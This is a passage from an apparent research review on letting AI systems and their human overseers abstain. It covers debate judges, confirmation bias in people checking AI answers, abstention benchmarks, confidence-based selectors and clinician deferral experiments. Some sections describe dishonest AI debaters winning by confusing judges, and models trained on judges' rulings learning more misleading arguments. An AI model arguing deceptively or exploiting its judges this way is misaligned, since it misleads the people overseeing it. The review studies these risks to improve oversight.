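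Prior opinions are one plausible reason these judges were overconfident while Khan and colleagues' judges were not. The two studies also differed in how they selected judges and in the kind of evidence available. A quotation can often settle a question about a story, but two scientific studies of whether a mask is effective can have conflicting results.

Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that, when a debate is available, it is better to offer judges the option to abstain after it than before it. People who began with less than 40% confidence in their own answer finished with 76.7% accuracy after a debate and 56.4% after a consultancy. If they could have abstained at the start, many of them might have done so and missed the arguments that helped them.

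### Should a debate judge be allowed to abstain?

Most debate experiments require the judge to favour one side, at least slightly. An explicit option to abstain would make it harder for a dishonest debater to win, because the judge would have to find the dishonest case good enough and the honest reply inadequate, and could otherwise decline to rule. It would also make it harder for an honest debater to win, since being slightly more convincing would no longer be enough. Supporters of debate may accept this drawback because they already assume the honest side has an advantage.

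The results from Khan and colleagues support both parts of this argument. With the 75% cut-off, dishonest debaters' wins fall by about two-thirds, from 12 to about 4 per 100 questions, and honest debaters' wins fall by less than a third, from 88 to 61. Among the questions the judge still decides, honest debaters win about 16 for each one that dishonest debaters win, up from 7.

That calculation assumes that the debaters would argue the same way if the judge could abstain. A dishonest debater who can't win may still confuse the judge enough to prevent a ruling. Michael and colleagues' scoring already rewards this, because each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to their answer. Raising the judge's probability for the dishonest debater's answer from 10% to 50% raises that debater's score from −3.32 to −1 and lowers the honest debater's from −0.15 to −1.

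Confusion was a problem in earlier debates about physics that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano organized. Dishonest debaters could make long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, but neither side could confidently identify the faulty step. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem with their stories, but they warn that it might return with harder questions. They also point out that debate loses some of its power if a judge is so cautious that they rule only when one side has positively proved its case, because an opponent's failure to refute a claim then no longer counts as evidence for it.

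Another argument is that judges may not need the option to abstain. Debate may be most useful for low-stakes decisions, where no single error does serious harm and developers care about average performance. For such decisions, it matters less whether the judge abstains on a confusing question.

Ruling on every case is the better choice if a wrong answer loses no more points than a right answer earns. Under that rule, Khan and colleagues' judges score 76 by ruling on everything and 57 by declining the doubtful cases. If the penalty for an error is above about 3.3, declining those cases gives the higher average.

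Errors that matter little individually may also add up during training. When a developer uses judges' rulings to reward an AI, the AI learns which arguments succeed. If the same kind of misleading argument repeatedly fools judges, the errors will not cancel out, and the AI may learn to produce more such arguments. Discarding doubtful rulings would remove some of these errors but leave those that judges made with high confidence, which would then make up a larger share of the training examples.

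No published oversight experiment appears to have randomly assigned judges to forced or optional answering. Khan and colleagues applied their cut-off after the judges had finished, and Michael and colleagues let every judge express doubt, so neither study can show whether an "I decline" button would change how carefully judges read, how soon they stop or how debaters argue. If debate judges reacted like Charman's eyewitnesses, who became more cautious but no more discerning, the benefit might be smaller than the calculation suggests.

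A direct test would randomly assign judges to the two rules, tell the debaters which rule applied, and still collect the judges' best guesses on questions they declined to answer.

### Research that raises confidence in a wrong answer

In ordinary use, people often know that an AI is usually right, which gives them a reason to defer to it. Consultancy experiments in which the AI is right half the time remove that reason. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges under the more realistic condition. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of them, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

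In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. After the conversations, the odds people gave to the AI's answer rose about 4.5-fold when the AI was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. People could therefore partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but on average they still became more confident in the wrong answers.

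Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. They did better than the others on questions the AI got wrong, but not overall, and their Brier score was worse (0.376 versus 0.329). The researchers attribute this to the AI's high accuracy. The group that saw no opposing arguments trusted the AI's answers more, and those answers were right three-quarters of the time. An opposing argument can thus help a judge notice an error, but it can also make the judge doubt a right answer.

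Participants sometimes succeeded by questioning the AI. The researchers read all 72 conversations in which a person answered correctly although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions may work less well with newer models that make consistent mistakes, or with models that deliberately hide something.

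The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without other AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half the participants also received an AI-written list of points to check.

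The list did not improve accuracy. People who received it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Despite sixteen hours of research per person, neither group scored higher than the 75% that someone would have got by copying GPT-4's answer every time.

Doing research also made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This matters for abstention because people who are unsure naturally look things up. Someone who would have declined to answer after reading the AI's answer may feel ready to give that answer after 20 minutes of searching, although it is no more likely to be right.

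Recchia and colleagues interpret this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A wrong answer about surgery may also seem better supported after a search because the sources that are easy to find are simplified or misleading. To isolate the bias, researchers could randomly assign people to do the same research before or after seeing the AI's answer. In this study, both main groups saw the answer first. A separate group worked without AI help, but it had only ten members, who were not randomly assigned.

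The scoring gave participants little reason to stay undecided. The researchers counted a final probability of 50% as half a right answer, so declining to answer these two-option questions earned no more on average than guessing. If a right answer had earned one point and a wrong answer had lost nine, the same participants would have lost an average of about 1.6 points per question, and many would have needed to leave their sliders at 50% to avoid losing points.

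### "Answer if I know, otherwise defer"

Earlier evidence had looked more hopeful. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped participants. If so, ordinary conversation might be enough for a non-expert to catch an AI's errors.

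In *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the same paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed those conversations and suggested a simpler explanation. Bowman and colleagues had used two sets of questions, one testing factual knowledge and the other comprehension of long stories. On the factual questions, people who ended with the right answer sent an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people did not talk to the model at all. This would make sense if participants answered the questions they knew and relied on the model for the rest.

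A person who answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without any skill at spotting the AI's errors. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and the AI is right 70% of the time on both the known and the unknown ones. The person gets 30 right on their own and 49 by copying the AI on the other 70, for a total of 79, which is nine more than the AI alone. They still pass on all 21 of the AI's errors on the unknown questions.

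The advantage nearly disappears as the AI improves. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same strategy produces 98.6 right answers out of 100, only 0.6 more than copying everything. Recchia and colleagues are therefore mainly concerned that the earlier gains may not last. People overseeing a stronger AI would have to detect its errors on questions they can't answer themselves, which they never do under this strategy.

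The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same link between long conversations and wrong answers even if the conversations helped. The link was also absent on the story questions. Participants had only five minutes with each long story, so they would rarely have known the answer beforehand, and something else must explain why people working with the model did better on these questions. Cross-examination is one possibility. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, short conversations did not predict higher accuracy.

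A judge who can abstain has another choice on the 70 unknown questions, which is to decline them instead of deferring to the AI. The table uses the same invented example with a penalty of nine points per error:

| What the judge does with unknown questions | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the AI's answer | −110 | 86 |
| Decline | 30 | 30 |

Answering known questions and declining the rest is much better with the weaker AI, but loses 56 points with the stronger one. To choose between declining the unknown questions and accepting the AI's answers to them, the judge needs to know whether the AI's accuracy on those questions is above the 90% threshold, but doesn't need to identify individual errors.

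It is hard for a judge to estimate from experience how accurate the AI is on questions they can't answer, because they can check it only on questions they already know. If the AI gets 29 out of 30 known questions right, the judge may conclude that it is reliable enough to copy. That estimate will be too high if the questions that are difficult for the judge are also difficult for the AI.

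## Benchmarks and simulations: can machine confidence pick the questions to decline?

A judge who can't estimate how often an AI is right on unfamiliar questions could instead let the system filter the answers. If an AI is less confident when it is wrong, a program can withhold its low-confidence answers before anyone reads them. Researchers can test this with few resources, using questions with known answers.

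### Turning confidence into abstention

The program needs a score for how likely each answer is to be right. A language model builds text from short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each, so the program can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but companies that sell access to models often don't reveal these probabilities. The program can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, but this costs more and doesn't catch mistakes the model makes every time. A third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is often too high.

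Developers therefore check the scores on held-out questions, which played no part in training the model, and choose a cut-off from the results. Here is an invented example with 200 such questions:

| Cut-off | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 140 | 60 | 70% | −400 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 124 | 26 | 83% | −110 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 91 | 9 | 91% | 10 |
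| 0.9 | 30% | 57 | 3 | 95% | 30 |

With a penalty of nine, the best of these cut-offs is 0.9. Lowering it to 0.8 would add 34 right answers and 6 wrong ones, for a net loss of 20 points. The program then withholds every new answer that scores below 0.9.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making models abstain on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Whenever a model declined a question, the researchers asked for its best guess to count the right answers it had withheld. With no instructions about abstaining, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong.

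| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to reply "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 78% | 88% | 53% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 68% | 66% | 18% |

The instruction to reply "I don't know" doesn't specify how confident a model must be to answer, and models responded very differently. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while a small Llama model from Meta answered 0.2%.

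Zong and colleagues also tried announcing payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so that answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 70%. Alongside the payoffs, they asked for a confidence rating and supplied a short list of principles about honesty. Averaged over three models, the gap between the share of wrong answers withheld and the share of right answers withheld was 28.7% larger than with a cut-off on stated confidence at the same coverage. On GPT-5 mini, the simple cut-off did slightly better. With the payoffs announced, GPT-5 mini was right on about 65% of the questions it answered, below the 70% threshold.

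### Questions without an answer

Every PopQA question has an answer, but people also ask questions that have none or that leave out essential information. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), someone whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give her but doesn't state her weight. The right response is to ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

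AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion, lack necessary facts, or are unclear about what the person wants. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Caveats and partial answers count as abstentions if the model avoids a definite answer.

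Results ranged from near-perfect recall on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models gave more right answers, but they abstained 24% less often on average when they should have. They often expressed doubt or invented the missing fact in their written working, then gave a definite final answer.

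That comparison used two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also used a small Llama model to recognize abstentions, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Adding a system prompt (a standing instruction) that described when to abstain improved recall for both kinds of model without causing many more needless abstentions. So at least part of the problem was that models didn't abstain unless told to.

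### Adding "Unknown" to the options

AbstentionBench treats failure to abstain as the main problem. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for unnecessary abstention by adding "Unknown" to the possible answers. They tested small, fast versions of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models on true-or-false logic puzzles and on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

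On the puzzles, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and the share of questions they answered correctly fell by 19.8 points. On the four-option questions, they chose it less than 8% of the time, with little change in accuracy. Relabelling the true-or-false options as A, B and C changed little, so the layout of the options did not cause this difference. Offering an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had much the same effect, and one model described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

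When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the puzzles on which models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. They concluded that the abstentions reflected a bias rather than an inability to answer. But a coin toss gets 50% on these puzzles, so if a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, 66% means it knew about a third of them. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a model with 66% accuracy should answer when a wrong answer loses one point but abstain when it loses nine.

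The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the harder set of puzzles show how much the penalty matters:

| Per 100 puzzles | True or false only | With "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.4 | 53.0 |
| Wrong | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| Declined | 0 | 42.4 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 57 | 48 |
| Score if an error costs 9 | −116 | 12 |

The model lost 25 right answers and avoided 17 errors, so the option helps if an error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

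"Unknown" can also be an answer to a logic puzzle, meaning that the premises don't determine whether a claim is true. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always cited the puzzle rather than their own ability. Some of these abstentions may therefore be wrong answers to the puzzles, which would help explain why abstentions were rarer on factual questions. Either way, the share of "Unknown" replies depends partly on how a benchmark offers the option, so it isn't a pure measure of a model's uncertainty.

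### A selector that worked on one set of questions

A program that checks each answer after the model produces it reduces this dependence on the prompt. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two such programs on short factual questions. Both judged the same answers, which came from Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model from Alibaba, working without a search engine.

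The simpler program, a filter, prompted Qwen to judge whether its answer was true and compared the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". The researchers then used 500 trivia questions to convert this score into a calibrated probability. The other program, a learned selector, was a copy of Qwen. They trained it on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong and calibrated it the same way.

The answer thresholds were 65% and 85%, which correspond to scoring where one error cancels out about 1.9 and 5.7 right answers, respectively. The test used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

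| Questions and threshold | Filter: coverage | Filter: selective accuracy | Selector: coverage | Selector: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40.2% | 77.0% | 41% | 83.8% |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1% | 100% (2 answers) | 20.9% | 88.7% |
| NQ-Open, 65% | 21.2% | 36.8% | 14.7% | 54.3% |
| NQ-Open, 85% | 0.2% | 0% (1 answer) | 4.3% | 66.2% |

On TriviaQA, the selector's accuracy exceeded both thresholds, so its answers were worth giving. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector answered 31% of the questions with an error rate of 14.5%, while the filter answered 20% with an error rate of 23.0%. Without calibration, the filter let through 71% of the answers, and more than a third of those were wrong.

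On NQ-Open, the selector's accuracy fell short of both thresholds, so leaving every question blank would have scored higher. Yet the selector was much better than the filter at ranking right answers above wrong ones there, with an AUC of 0.787 against 0.648. A likely problem is that the selector was calibrated only on trivia questions. Answers it rated above 85% were right only 66% of the time on NQ-Open. Recalibrating it on a few hundred NQ-Open questions might have produced a better cut-off, but Terven and colleagues deliberately tested it without recalibrating.

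Their grading also exaggerated the errors, because the program that marked the answers rejected correct ones that differed from the expected wording. A human reviewer with AI help checked 150 responses and found that 40 marked as wrong were right. Correcting these labels raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, with a margin of error that included zero. The selector therefore showed no advantage over always abstaining, but it may not have been worse either. Its advantage over the filter on TriviaQA barely changed after the correction.

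### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because the usual scoring rewards it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it averages 64 points and 36 errors, and ranks higher on the leaderboard.

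Ravikumar points out that four well-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for declining to answer. On MMLU's four-option questions, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. Developers compare new models on such benchmarks and sometimes train on the same questions, so the incentive to guess can affect a model directly.

Earlier experiments by Terven and colleagues support this argument. They trained two versions of each of three models, one with a reward only for right answers and one with a penalty for errors. When the researchers also penalized errors in scoring, the versions trained with a penalty scored 0.13 to 0.45 points higher per question on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. But only Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA scored above zero, the score for always abstaining. Training with a penalty greatly reduced bad guesses but did not reliably teach the models when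 to answer.

Telling a model the threshold worked even less well. The original Qwen3-14B, with the threshold stated in its prompt, still answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. In their later study, Terven and colleagues trained it with penalties in four different ways. The trained models answered between 28% and 46% of the questions, but the results varied from run to run, and only one of the four methods had an average score above zero. This kind of training is difficult partly because it compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, the penalty for answering lowers every score equally and cancels out, so a model that never abstains gets no signal that it should.

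### Ranking models at a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, so that guessing would no longer raise a model's expected score when its confidence is below a stated threshold. In September 2026, Ravikumar proposed ranking models by their scores at several such thresholds and listing each model's abstention rate and a measure of its calibration beside its score.

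Some benchmarks already penalize errors. Ravikumar cites AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge with a penalty of one for each wrong answer, on which only three of 36 leading models scored above zero. The other 33 would have done at least as well by leaving every question blank, though newer models may do better.

One objection to penalizing wrong answers is that a model can rank higher just by abstaining more. When Ravikumar rescored SimpleQA, a factual test, with a penalty of one for each wrong answer, GPT-4o scored −22.6 and ranked below Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, at −14.5. GPT-4o answered nearly every question and got 39% of its answers right. Claude 3 Haiku answered a quarter of the questions and got only 21% of its answers right, so it ranked higher because it answered fewer questions, not because it chose them better. Showing that always abstaining scores zero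 at least warns readers that neither model was worth consulting at that penalty. Publishing results with smaller penalties would also show how many more questions GPT-4o answered correctly.

Another objection is that developers have already trained models to abstain more sensibly, without new benchmarks. Ravikumar accepts that this has helped but considers reform necessary for errors that a model doesn't recognize as uncertain. Part of his evidence is a 24% drop in AbstentionBench, a figure that comes from two old pairs of models. He would no longer consider reform necessary if training alone brought the remaining error below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark.

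The proposal also has practical problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses points for a correct answer, and a study that Ravikumar cites found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions. Benchmarks would have to distinguish "I don't know" from a refusal on safety grounds, which doesn't measure what a model knows. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that the way a benchmark offers the option to abstain could also change how models rank. Finally, the proposal covers only short answers that are either right or wrong, not long reports that mix sound and unsound claims.

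Even with these problems, a ranking at several thresholds seems more useful than accuracy alone to anyone who knows roughly how bad an error would be. The ranking is still based on averages over the benchmark's questions, so a hospital or law firm would need to test the model on its own questions.

### A guarantee for the answers that remain

A cut-off may look safe on held-out questions by luck. The last row of the invented table shows an error rate of 5%, based on only three errors in 60 answers. A system with a true error rate of 10.8% would make three or fewer errors in about one in ten samples of that size. With 30 errors in 600 answers, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6% instead of 10.8%.

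*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this kind of upper limit to provide a guarantee for AI evaluators, which choose the better of two pieces of text in place of a human rater. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with human raters. The procedure starts with a very strict cut-off, loosens it step by step and stops before the upper limit on disagreement exceeds 10%. With 90% certainty, the evaluator will then agree with human raters on at least 90% of the new cases it accepts.

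They tested this on pairs of summaries, using 500 human judgments to set the cut-off and repeating the test with 1,000 random divisions of the data:

| Method, with a target of 90% agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo judges if at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cut-off from GPT-4-turbo's observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
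| Cut-off from the upper limit, several models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using the upper limit instead of the observed error rate reduced coverage by only two points and nearly doubled the share of runs that met the target. The last method also saved money by starting with a cheap model and passing a case to a more expensive one only if the cheap model was unsure. On a set of chatbot conversations with a target of 80% agreement, it covered 79.1% of the cases, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those judgments.

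The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, but the evaluator then accepts few cases. To improve the score, Jung and colleagues showed the model examples of five raters' choices, asked it for a judgment in the style of each, and averaged the results. For GPT-4-turbo's judgments of chatbot replies, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of raters, not truth. If a fluent falsehood misleads most raters, an evaluator that makes the same mistake counts as correct. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the cut-off. Terven and colleagues' selector had no such guarantee, but its failure on NQ-Open shows what can happen when the questions change.

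### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jung and colleagues' method left 44% of the summaries without a judgment. Someone who needs a judgment on every summary could send those to people, but that helps only if people judge them better than the AI does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Raters had to mark each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

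An AI rater with a search engine judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences reduced the number of errors by about 30 and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The measured gain may be slightly too large, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

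The human raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them to avoid it and counted it as an error. The raters were therefore nearly forced to answer on the sentences most likely to deserve an abstention. With a penalty of nine points per error, the human verdicts on those 280 sentences would lose an average of 1.9 points each. Labeling the sentences as unverified would be better if an error did more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a right verdict did good.

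Jain and colleagues then gave new groups of raters different kinds of AI help. Search results with quoted evidence worked best. On doubtful sentences where the AI's verdict was right, they raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with help and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test with more raters per sentence, the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

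Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, even though the score was low and fairly well calibrated. Showing the verdict alone did no clear harm. Raters who saw AI arguments for both verdicts did not over-rely on the AI, but the arguments also didn't help them when the AI was right.

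As the raters gained experience, evidence stopped helping them on the doubtful sentences. By a later round, their unaided individual accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall on the doubtful sentences. A company that tested such a system only on new staff could therefore choose a form of help that later makes them less accurate.

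### Routing across different tasks

Fact-checking may be an unusually favourable case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried similar routing on a mixture of knowledge questions, fact-checking, long documents and deception detection. GPT-5 mini alone was right on 68.9% of the 952 test items, and routing the doubtful ones to people raised this to 69.3%, a gain of about four items. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. The AI's stated confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so it couldn't be used to identify those items.

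Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on the least certain items from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of this gain came from items where the AI was right, so the help mainly led people to adopt correct answers. It did little to help them catch errors, since the improvement on items where the AI was wrong was small and could have been due to chance.

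A small 2026 test, *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, also found that the type of task matters. Across 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, confidence was informative for mathematics, general knowledge and questions about common misconceptions, but of little value for repairing software. This is possibly because a software repair depends on many steps, and a single confidence figure may not reflect the one that fails. The test used two older models and one software benchmark, so it can't show that confidence is useless for programming in general. It does suggest that a company shouldn't set a confidence cut-off on quiz questions and then use it to decide which software changes a person should review.

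### Simulated deferral in medicine

Hospitals keep old scans along with the doctors' original readings and the eventual diagnoses. Researchers can use these records to simulate deferral without new patients. They run an AI on the scans, accept its answer where it is confident, and use the doctor's recorded reading for the rest.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 scans, and the AI is confident about 800 of them and right on 96% of those. On the other 200, the AI would be right 70% of the time, and the doctors' recorded readings were right 85% of the time. The AI alone gets 908 scans right. If it defers those 200 to the doctors, the total rises to 768 + 170 = 938, and the doctors read only a fifth of the scans.

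This calculation assumes that doctors would read the 200 deferred scans just as they did without AI. The original doctors saw those scans among hundreds of easier ones, with no reason to treat them differently. With the new system, a doctor would see only the difficult scans and would know that the AI had declined them. The doctor might take more care, or might take the deferral as a sign that there is little to find. If accuracy on the deferred scans rose to 90%, the system would get 948 scans right overall. If it fell to 70%, the system would lose its entire gain over the AI alone.

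Jain and colleagues criticize standard research on deferral for treating people as "static oracles", whose accuracy stays the same whatever the system does. Their own figure of 89.3% rests on the same assumption, because it combines AI verdicts with ratings from people who judged every sentence without knowing an AI was involved. More archived cases would make the estimate more precise but couldn't remove the assumption, since none of the recorded decisions came from a doctor who knew an AI had declined to answer.

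## Experiments on how people decide when the AI declines

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind simulated deferral, that doctors decide cases the AI declines as they would any other. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who care for patients with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath). Each case calls for separate decisions on whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), because a patient may have any combination of these three common causes, or none.

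### Deferral to clinicians

Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients from a short case description, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The researchers had built 45 cases from hospital records. The clinicians had no AI help with the first three patients. For the other six, an AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the condition was likely. The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that would probably mislead them. For example, the AI might score a patient for heart failure and COPD but defer on pneumonia.

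The table covers only the conditions where nearly all of the AI's predictions were wrong. It shows missed treatments as a share of the patients who needed the treatment, and needless treatments as a share of those who didn't.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

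Seeing wrong predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points, and withholding those predictions recovered 5 of the points. The recovery came entirely from a drop in needless treatments, which returned to the level without AI. Clinicians missed as many needed treatments when the AI withheld a wrong prediction as when it showed one.

Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group only with the unaided cases. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 50% was statistically significant, as was the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42%. The smaller drop in accuracy, from 62% to 55%, was not significant, and they reported no test of the 5-point gain from withholding.

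How much withholding helps depends on how bad a missed treatment is. Suppose that half of 100 patients need a treatment, and that a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm:

| Total harm per 100 patients | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed treatment does 1 unit of harm | 35.5 | 48 | 41.5 |
| A missed treatment does 9 units of harm | 159.5 | 212 | 209.5 |

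Withholding predictions undoes about half the damage from the wrong ones if missed and unnecessary treatments are equally harmful, but only about a twentieth if a missed treatment is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary one. Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may well be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

Tiredness may have contributed to the rise in missed treatments, since all the clinicians saw the unaided cases first and the rise was about equally large in both AI groups. But on conditions where the AI's predictions were mostly right, missed treatments fell slightly in the later cases, from 15% to 13% in one group and 11% in the other, which is some evidence against tiredness. A group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether tiredness played a part.

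The other reason is that the researchers chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting the data. By that measure, withholding wrong predictions prevented almost all the harm they caused. Clinicians' diagnoses were right 63% of the time without AI, 53% when they saw wrong predictions and 62% when those predictions were withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% when the AI deferred, but this could be due to chance.

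### A selector that knew the diagnoses

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by comparing the AI's output with the true diagnoses, which at least four physicians had established for each patient from the medical records. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions (three for each of the 45 patients). About 11% of those withheld were correct, which they included deliberately to imitate a selector that makes mistakes. Of the remaining 107 predictions, 91% were correct, which implies that about ten wrong ones were still shown, although according to the paper's main text the selector withheld every wrong prediction.

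This procedure makes the mechanism look better than it would in practice, because it relies on knowing the correct diagnosis. A real selector has to use something like the AI's confidence instead, so it will withhold many right predictions along with the wrong ones. That would matter here, because right predictions helped. On the 107 conditions with mostly right predictions, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when they saw every score and 83% when the AI deferred on other conditions.

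Weighting both sets of predictions by their size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the wrong scores withheld. Average accuracy was therefore highest when the AI deferred, despite the missed treatments. But the 2-point gain over showing every score depends on a selector that no hospital could build.

Because the artificial selector withheld almost nothing useful, its mistakes can't explain why clinicians missed more treatments. The cause must be how clinicians responded to the deferral, or the order of the cases.

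### Reading a deferral as "no"

Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations. First, clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the AI had found no sign of the condition. The researchers tried to prevent this with a compulsory question, which clinicians could pass only by agreeing that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but someone who answered correctly could still misread a deferral a few minutes later. Second, the scores that remained on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure can explain the patient's breathlessness that way and may look less hard for pneumonia. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily.

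Forgetting is a less plausible explanation, because the form asked clinicians to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient. Their ratings fit a shift toward "no": when the AI deferred, false alarms in diagnosis fell from 28% to 21% and missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, so accuracy hardly changed. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and the pattern could come from either availability bias or clinicians reading a deferral as "no". Researchers could test which by having the AI defer on all three conditions at once. Availability bias should then disappear, because there would be no scores to draw attention, but clinicians who read a deferral as "no" would still undertreat.

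If a real system defers because it is unsure, reading the deferral as "no" can be the opposite of the right inference. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia:

| AI's output | Patients | With pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "no" | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Defers | 140 | 30 | 21% |
| Confident "yes" | 60 | 54 | 90% |

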